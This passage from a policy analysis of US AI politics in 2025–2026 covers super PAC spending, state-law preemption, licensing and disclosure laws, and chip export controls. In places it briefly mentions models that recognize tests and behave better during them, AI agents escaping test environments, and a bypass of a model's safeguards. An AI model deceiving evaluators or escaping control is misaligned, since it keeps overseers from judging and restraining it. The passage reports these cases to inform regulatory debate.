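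The industry's advertisements often had little to do with AI. Before the March primary in Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on one that called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it mentioned technology investment and defeating China but did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination. Such advertisements let a company help elect an ally to Congress without defending an unpopular position.

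Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the networks were also sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to see that anyone who pushed AI rules without consulting the industry would become a target, while Public First wanted to assure them of financial support. If the signal works, a network can influence legislators even in districts where it spends no money.

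### Alex Bores and the Manhattan primary

The networks tested this theory in New York. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for AI developers, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Outside spending from all sources was above $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the 2026 elections, according to Sataua.

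Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same regulation. In his victory speech, he told Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies he associated with the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Bores lost to Lasher, who held similar views on AI rules. The result doesn't show that the attack on Bores worked, because observers expected Lasher to win and he had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. It also doesn't show that safety money is harmless to the candidates who receive it. A voter who distrusts AI companies might see Anthropic's support for Bores as a warning, whatever the company wants from Congress.

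On the same day in Utah, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after attacking AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He faced different voters from Bores in a much smaller race, so the two results are weak evidence about the effect of money. But the two campaigns show that candidates in both parties thought hostility to AI companies would help them.

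### The November midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They spent most of it before the general election. By late October, the super PAC Leading the Future had put only $7.4 million into general-election races and still had $34 million. It eventually spent about $10 million on those races, mostly on safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes a change in AI groups' tactics to a backlash in both parties.

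The table shows some of the more competitive races, with figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million from two industry groups for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
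| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; $612,000 from a pro-regulation group against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D); $857,000 from Public First for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
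| Nebraska Senate | $274,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Democrats won every race in the table that had a Democratic candidate, regardless of which network had helped them. Leading the Future backed Republicans who lost and a Democrat who won. Public First backed a Republican who lost in Florida and opposed one who lost in Colorado. The national swing toward the Democrats explains these results better than either network's money or views on AI.

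South Carolina is the most likely exception. The AI industry spent more there than on any other competitive general-election race, which gave the Democrat, Annie Andrews, an easy line of attack. She called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and presented Graham as more interested in data centers than in the cost of living. Andrews won by 4.4 points in a heavily Republican state. But she also campaigned on costs and corruption, and Democrats flipped Senate seats in states where AI money played a much smaller part.

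Newsweek rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. This means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, because if most House Republicans were boosters, most of the losers would be too. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, interprets the results as a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. That interpretation fits the surveys of voters' priorities. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives more weight to anger over data centers, which voters also rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Both explanations can be partly right, since many people blame data centers for higher electricity bills.

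Politicians may blame data centers for Jon Husted's defeat in Ohio's Senate race even if researchers can't confirm that link. In August the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee warned AI companies in a private memo that Husted could lose his seat over data centers. If he lost and data centers got the blame, the committee wrote, politicians elsewhere "will not go near the next one", as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Are Terrified of the Backlash*. Husted lost despite more than $64 million from cryptocurrency groups. Even if inflation decided the race, a senator who believes the memo will be warier of the AI industry.

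The industry still has a long list of winners because it funded many candidates who were almost certain to win. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy that buys or rewards loyalty and improves a super PAC's record. How the newly elected members act on bills is a better measure of success, but that won't be known until 2027. Some of the people closest to the money already had doubts. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

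### The fight to override state laws

The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws shows that a little-noticed provision can lose support once it attracts attention. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would otherwise have opposed the bill.

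Once the moratorium became known, state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected to it. In an Echelon Insights poll that month for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, nearly three in five likely voters opposed the moratorium, including half of Republicans. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

Supporters of preempting state AI laws tried again in November, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, 57 percent of voters opposed the attempt, 19 percent supported it, and about a quarter gave no opinion. Trump voters opposed it by 43 to 25 percent. The question mentioned the military bill, which may have increased opposition, and Public Citizen, which collected these polls, campaigns against preemption. Congress left preemption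 out of the bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, and asked for a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws but spare those on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so states could keep enforcing theirs unless a court or Congress intervened.

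The most serious attempt at a bargain came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

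Distrust of Washington makes this kind of bargain hard. The freeze would bind the states even if federal officials ran the audits badly, so anyone who doubts those officials would be accepting a certain loss for an uncertain gain. In the Echelon poll, voters preferred the states to the federal government as AI regulators by more than three to one. In this case, distrust of government protected regulation because voters who doubted Congress could turn to the states.

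Opponents also had the easier task because they only had to block a change, and the obstacles that make a national safety law difficult to pass helped them. By late November 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, had contested every federal move toward preemption since the previous December. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the group's view that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws.

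Democrats will control both chambers in January 2027, but Trump can still veto what they pass. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect AI laws to keep varying from state to state, though they think the new Congress could produce a federal standard. It would need to be strict enough for Democrats and offer enough relief from state laws for Trump to sign it.

### A coalition with different reasons for distrust

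The 99–1 vote brought together people who rarely agree. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the final effort to remove the moratorium, partly because her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Progressive Democrats opposed the moratorium as a gift to large companies. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe and the public supports it.

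Protecting children is the coalition's most reliable cause. In the Echelon poll, 81 percent of likely voters said Congress shouldn't stop states from protecting children's safety and privacy online. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have sponsored a bill to keep minors away from AI companions. Voters also support stricter measures. A January 2025 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that 73 percent supported safety standards and government approval before companies release advanced models, with no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

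Newsweek found that the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress had similar scores on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. The exception was data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on a scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) and Democrats averaged 1.97. A Republican can therefore vote to regulate chatbots and still welcome a data center, while many Democrats would restrict both.

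Its members also distrust different elites. Progressives tend to worry that AI will make a few owners richer and cost workers their jobs. Many conservatives worry that AI will affect families and that companies will use it to impose liberal views. Some on the right fear a powerful federal regulator as much as they fear the companies. In Kansas, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement warning that politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate AI "for their benefit". Someone who believes that could join Sanders in opposing preemption but disagree with him about a new federal agency.

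Such a coalition can block laws more easily than it can pass them. Its members had to agree only that states should keep their powers to defeat the moratorium, but to pass a national law they would have to choose a regulator, fund it and decide how much it may demand of American companies while Chinese ones catch up. Republicans would also have to break with a president most of their voters like.

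### What moved President Trump

On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

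Trump had reason to worry about public opinion on AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 52 percent disapproved of his handling of AI policy and only 19 percent approved, about half the share who approved of his performance as president. Among Republicans, 73 percent put safety ahead of innovation, but only 28 percent thought Trump did. According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters thought his administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough.

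The timing fits the idea that he softened his tone to limit the damage, but that idea has two problems. First, opinion had probably become less hostile by the time he accepted guardrails. In Navigator's polling, Republicans had warmed to AI after he argued for self-regulation, so he was leading his voters at least as much as following them. Second, if voters were pushing him toward regulation, his party's defeat on November 3 should have pushed him further, but sixteen days later he was rejecting robust rules.

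Public opinion therefore explains the change in Trump's tone better than it explains his policy. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a voluntary promise to a licensing requirement, so the word reassures worried voters without committing him to a law that technology investors would fight. In the *Trump and AI* survey, 42 percent of Republicans weren't sure what they thought of his AI policy, and undecided Republicans are unlikely to punish him for its details. Other pressures may also have mattered, including the September warnings from AI executives and his advisers' concerns about national security. If Congress sends him a safety bill in 2027, he will have to decide which guardrails to accept.

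## Licensing and approval before release

A licensing law would be one of the strictest AI rules Congress could pass, because a company couldn't release a powerful model until the government approved it. Governments already approve new drugs and airliners this way. No American law requires a license for an AI model, and since 2023 legislators who wanted such a requirement have ended up with weaker rules or none.

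### How a license would work

Congress would first have to decide which models need a license. The simplest method is to count the calculations a company uses to train a model. California's safety law, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The count is hard to dispute, but it is a crude measure of danger because better training methods let later models do the same things with fewer calculations. Testing what a model can do is more accurate, but it gives more discretion to whoever designs the test. People who distrust the government may suspect that a company the president dislikes will get a harder test.

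The company would then submit evidence, probably including tests of whether the model could escape human control, break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. Distrust of the companies matters most at this step, because the company usually runs the first tests and could leave out the worst results. Some models can also recognize a test and behave better during it, so even an honest company might submit misleading evidence.

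Reviewers would check the evidence and repeat some of the tests. An official would then approve the model, attach conditions or refuse, and the company could appeal to a court. Some proposals would instead let companies release models unless the government blocks them. The difference matters most when an agency is short of staff. If companies finish 15 models in a year and the agency can review only ten, the other five must wait under a licensing law but can be released unreviewed under a power to block. Voters should therefore prefer licensing if they expect regulators to be lax, and the power to block if they expect regulators to abuse their power.

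For a small developer, the delay could cost more than the tests. A startup that spends $2 million a month would spend $6 million during a 90-day review before earning anything from its model. A large company would lose sales too, but it would have other products to sell. Legislators can exempt small developers, though that doesn't help a company that grows past the limit. Developers of open models can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so they might be unable to meet a license's conditions however much they spend.

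### From Altman's testimony to California's veto

In his May 2023 Senate testimony, Sam Altman proposed an agency that could grant licenses to AI companies and revoke them if the companies broke safety rules. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an independent body to license advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The framework would also let people harmed by AI sue the companies responsible. The senators anticipated the charge of regulatory capture and called for strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff.

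Their framework never became law, but not because the public opposed it. Axios' *Exclusive poll* describes a July 2023 survey in which 56 percent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14 percent opposed it. In the same survey, 82 percent didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, commissioned the poll, but the wording alone is unlikely to explain a 42-point lead.

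Distrust among politicians and investors probably did more damage. According to *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026), David Sacks warned on his podcast in 2023 that the leading AI companies would push for rules only they could meet. In July 2024 JD Vance, then a senator, said he worried about overregulation that would "entrench the tech incumbents". Concern about China was also a reason to move quickly. A bipartisan Senate plan published in May 2024 proposed spending $32 billion a year on AI research and development but did not propose licensing. Few voters were following the issue closely enough to punish senators for leaving it out.

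California came closer to requiring approval in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. It also would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, though they wouldn't have needed permission before a release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

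Newsom gave a technical reason: the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open-source AI, had objected that the bill would place undue burdens on open-source developers and limit startups' access to advanced models. Some opponents also appear to have misdescribed the bill, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) argues that potential misrepresentations influenced its final amendment.

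It is hard to say which opponents of SB 1047 mattered most. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account by the bill's supporters, describes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as the loudest opponent but perhaps not the most politically influential.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers models according to the size of their training run but asks much less of developers. The burden on the industry therefore probably mattered more to him than the method of choosing models. The two reasons are partly connected, though, because covering the wrong models does less harm when the law requires only disclosure.

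### The turn to disclosure

SB 53 became law in late September 2025 (Carnegie California, 2025). It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who warn of dangers. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. An earlier version also required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

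New York's RAISE Act became milder in a similar way. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 barred companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law and lower the maximum fine to $3 million.

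Disclosure laws are easier to pass because they cost companies little and give officials little power. No official can refuse permission, so it is harder for opponents to argue that the state will favor established firms or let China catch up. The laws also work reasonably well for people who distrust the regulator, since a journalist or a rival company can compare a developer's behavior with its published plan.

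These laws are weak because each company writes its own plan. A developer that commits to little is less likely to violate its plan, and the state can't stop it from releasing a model that the plan allows. Public distrust may have helped these laws pass, but it didn't preserve the stricter provisions that a distrustful public would presumably want.

### Approval without a licensing law

President Trump's officials at first dismissed government review before release, but by spring 2026 they were reviving the idea, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes. Security was probably a stronger motive than public opinion. In April Anthropic had limited access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software.

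Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, Taft attributes the delay to concern about American competitiveness and reports that the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

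The White House's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary system in which companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

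Lobbying and fear of losing to China explain these changes better than public distrust does. In a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. Only half of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required review.

Within weeks, the administration showed that it could stop a release anyway. Someone had found a way around the safeguards on Fable, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had built for wider release. Kahn reports that Amodei refused a request to withdraw Fable, and the government then imposed the export controls that took both models offline. More than 100 cybersecurity experts signed a letter arguing that other models could already do everything the flaw exposed. In late June, OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

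The administration was using much of the power of a licensing system without the protections a good licensing law would offer, such as published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. Kahn argues that Anthropic had a harder time than its rivals because it refused to flatter the White House. Politics may not fully explain this, since officials could point to a specific security flaw. But without published standards, outsiders can't tell whether the government would have treated a friendlier company the same way. People who distrust the government therefore have reason to want a licensing law, because it could limit a power the president already uses.

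### The federal bills of 2026

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes another proposal, sponsored by the California Democrat Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Because officials could use this power only in emergencies, voters would have to trust them with fewer decisions than under a licensing system.

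Senate leaders were discussing a bill that would come closer to licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. Like the Great American AI Act, the draft would also override state AI laws.

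The negotiators mainly disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts. Giving the testing to the Commerce Department would worsen its conflict of interest between testing AI and promoting AI exports. Congress also had other priorities. Cruz canceled a committee session before the August recess to focus on child safety.

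### Does the word "license" matter?

Most Americans support the main parts of a licensing system. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent of adults want companies to disclose safety-test results, 89 percent support independent review before release, and 80 percent (81 in the firm's full report) would let the federal government block a risky system. When asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies, 49 percent chose the government, 16 percent chose the companies and 35 percent weren't sure.

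Since 80 percent of adults support the power to block and 49 percent agree that the government should generally have the final say, at least 31 percent must support the first without agreeing with the second. One reason may be that the question about blocking described a system already "found to pose a risk" without specifying who had found it, so people could imagine an expert they trusted. Support for a real licensing law might be lower once voters knew which agency would decide.

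No published experiment seems to have tested whether the word "license" changes support. In its June survey, the AI Policy Institute described federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing to 78 percent for mandatory standards over no regulation. A formal review process "like new drugs" had 68 percent support. These questions described different policies, so they can't isolate the effect of a word, but they suggest that voters don't mind comparisons with drug approval, a strict form of licensing. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) also found regulation "like pharmaceuticals" among the three most popular approaches, though Republicans slightly preferred regulation "like software".

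Descriptions of the regulator seem to matter more. Pollsters described SB 1047 to Californians in very different ways in 2024. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) told voters that the bill could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats". A month later, the AI Policy Institute worked with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of AI regulation, to write questions that both sides considered fair. The table combines Rosenblatt's results with those in the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

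| What voters heard about SB 1047 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A new agency, startup fines, "state bureaucrats" and lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
| Its main requirements and one argument from each side | 62% | 25% |
| The names of prominent supporters and opponents | 48% | 33% |

A Democratic strategist quoted by The American Prospect called the first question "really badly biased", and it was misleading, since few small startups could spend $100 million training a model. But real campaign ads are often just as slanted. The bill's opponents could appeal to both distrust of government and concern for jobs, so it's unclear from the result which did more to reduce support.

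The last row suggests that support also depends on who is associated with a bill. Support among Democrats was 68 percent in the balanced question but 50 percent when pollsters named people on both sides. Republican support fell less, from 53 to 47 percent. The named supporters included Elon Musk and the opponents included Nancy Pelosi, which may explain why Democratic support fell more. But the last question also differed in asking people which side they agreed with, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the names.

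Verasight ran a cleaner test on another proposal, a bill that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. It randomly told about half its respondents that the bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders and the others only that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64 percent with Sanders's name and 69 percent without it, a difference that could be chance in a survey of this size. If the difference is real, naming the sponsor reduces support for a bill somewhat, but much less than a hostile description does.

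Voters may be similarly flexible about who writes the rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, even the less popular features, such as rules written by technology firms, received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. A licensing bill could probably survive an unpopular sponsor, but an advertising campaign against its regulator would be a greater threat to it.

### Inspectors the company can't choose

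People distrust evaluators partly because of who pays them. If an evaluator earns $1 million for each review and hopes to do five more for the same company, a failing report could cost it $5 million in future fees, even if no one at the company asks for a favor.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that changing this incentive can work. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied pollution auditors whom factories normally chose and paid. The auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit on particles in their smoke, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely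 report that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited polluted less.

An AI agency could copy this system by charging developers a fee and assigning the evaluators itself. Checking the evaluators' work would be harder, though. A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring smoke from the same chimney, but two competent teams might test an AI model in different ways and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

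METR, the evaluation group Anthropic suggested, shows that payment isn't the only problem. METR has said it doesn't take money from AI companies for its evaluations, but it uses free access to their models. Olson reports that METR conducted the evaluation of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, so it has experience that a new agency would lack. Skeptics still object to its ties to Anthropic. If evaluators had a legal right to test models, they wouldn't depend on companies' goodwill, but personal ties between former colleagues would remain.

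Some critics will also attack an evaluator's politics. During the dispute over Fable, Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, to assess the flaw. Kahn reports that a former White House official responded by citing the pronouns on her social media profile and her hat supporting Democrats. Having the agency choose evaluators would answer the complaint that Anthropic picked a friendly one, but it wouldn't satisfy people who object to an expert's politics unless both parties had a say in the appointments.

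Favoritism would be easier to detect if the agency published the reasons for its decisions. If it blocked one company's model and approved a similar one, the rejected company could cite the written decisions in court. Some details would have to stay secret because they could help attackers. The agency could publish a summary and show the rest to a judge, which would still reveal more than a classified test does.

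Limits on moving between the regulator and the industry have a larger drawback. If AI companies pay $600,000 a year more than the agency, a two-year ban on joining them would cost a departing official $1.2 million, and many good candidates would refuse the job as a result. A narrower rule could bar officials only from joining companies whose models they had reviewed, but there are so few frontier developers that this might still rule out most of the best jobs.

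Size thresholds are the most direct answer to the charge that licenses protect large companies, because a startup whose models fall below the threshold needs no license. But as Newsom pointed out, small models can be dangerous too. An agency could reduce that risk by using size to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which to restrict.

### Enforcement without a new agency

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Disclosure laws could help the FTC, because a published safety plan gives it specific promises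 to check. But the FTC usually acts after a company releases a product, and Democrats may not trust it to be impartial because President Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025.

Liability requires less trust in regulators than licensing does, because injured people can bring cases themselves and judges or juries decide them. In October a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The threat of a lawsuit works best for harms a company could afford to pay for. If a model caused $500 billion in damage and its developer was worth $50 billion, the victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses, and the developer would have too little reason to prevent losses it couldn't pay for.

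The European Union's AI Act goes further, though it lets companies release general-purpose models without a license. Companies must document these models, and those whose models pose systemic risks must also test them and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

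On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over a model that causes harm before its release. An American license that applied only to release would leave the same gap, so Congress would also need to cover testing and companies' internal use of their models.

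## Controls on chips and data centers

A licensing requirement can stop a company from releasing a model, but only after the company has trained it. Compute controls can work earlier, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips and a building with enough electricity to run them. The politics of chips and data centers have little in common. Chip rules mostly affect manufacturers and foreign customers, and specialists in Washington argue over the details. Data centers are large and visible to the people who live near them, and in 2026 many Americans signed petitions, went to court and voted to keep them out.

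### What the chip rules require

Export limits are the best-established chip rules. Since 2022, American companies have needed the Commerce Department's permission to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that the government still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 processors there case by case.

Some people suspect, with some reason, that export limits protect the largest AI companies. Chinese developers give away models that compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a shortage of chips slows these developers down. Supporters of the limits present this effect as an advantage. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, argues that every chip sold to an adversary leaves one fewer for American firms. But export limits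 also reduce Nvidia's sales, so they don't benefit the technology elite as a whole.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a company with 100,000 chips would reach that threshold in about 29 days, while a startup with 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years. The rule therefore applied to the largest companies. People who distrust the government could still object that it gave officials confidential information and might lead to licensing. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order, and Congress has not passed a replacement.

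The newest proposal is to check where chips are after they leave the country. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The bill could require exporters to check chips' locations through inspections, written statements from companies or location signals from the chips.

To check a location signal, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its coded reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that takes *t* seconds puts an upper limit on the chip's distance, *d*:

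d = c × t / 2

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometers a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip might be far away or the network might be busy.

Location checks raise fears of surveillance and remote shut-off. A chip that reports its location might also report other data, and a later law could allow the same connection to be used to disable it. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about such features in 2025. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether built-in controls would preserve foreign customers' trust in American technology.

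The version of the act that a House committee approved covers only chips in foreign countries, so it wouldn't track computers in the United States. The Center for AI Safety adds that companies, not the government, would have to prove where their chips are, and that data centers without an internet connection could use audits instead. This should reassure people who distrust only the government, but it would do less to reassure those who also distrust Nvidia or expect it to hand over its records whenever an official asks.

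Other critics worry that the checks would be too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's text lets the Commerce Department choose the method, and that one option is "periodic" audits. A smuggler who knew the date of an audit could bring the chips back for the day. The objection is sound because surprise inspections are much harder to cheat. The text also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

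### How chip rules advanced in Congress

Legislators moved the chip bills forward with little attention from the public. On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A voice vote doesn't record how each member voted, so voters would have had trouble holding anyone responsible. A week before the vote, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the computer maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In May the Senate passed a separate bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

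Pollsters have paid more attention to data centers than to chips. The Quinnipiac University Poll's March release and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* both report opinions about local data centers, but neither reports any about chip exports or location checks. Legislators therefore have little idea whether voters who distrust AI companies would see the chip bills as restraining those companies or helping them.

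The bills' supporters mostly distrust China and Nvidia. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, contrasts Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's statement that there was no evidence of evasion with a smuggling ring's $2.5 billion in sales. The Center for AI Safety worries about AI for different reasons but supports the same act. Members of this coalition can disagree about whether frontier AI is dangerous as long as they agree that American chips shouldn't reach China illegally.

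Nvidia gave its critics another reason to doubt the industry. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster wants the act to pass, and he said the representatives had put nothing in writing. If his account is accurate, Nvidia let its trade association question requirements that the company itself thought it could meet.

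By December the politics of chips had become much more public. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Huang appeared before congressional committees that week after a scandal over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal says the main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, but Congress had not yet voted on the final text.

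A year earlier, opponents had kept the preemption of state AI laws out of the same annual bill, but the chip bills would not take power away from the states. The strongest opponents of the chip bills are companies that sell chips, and Nvidia was in a poor position to lobby during a scandal.

### Data centers in the polls and on the ballot

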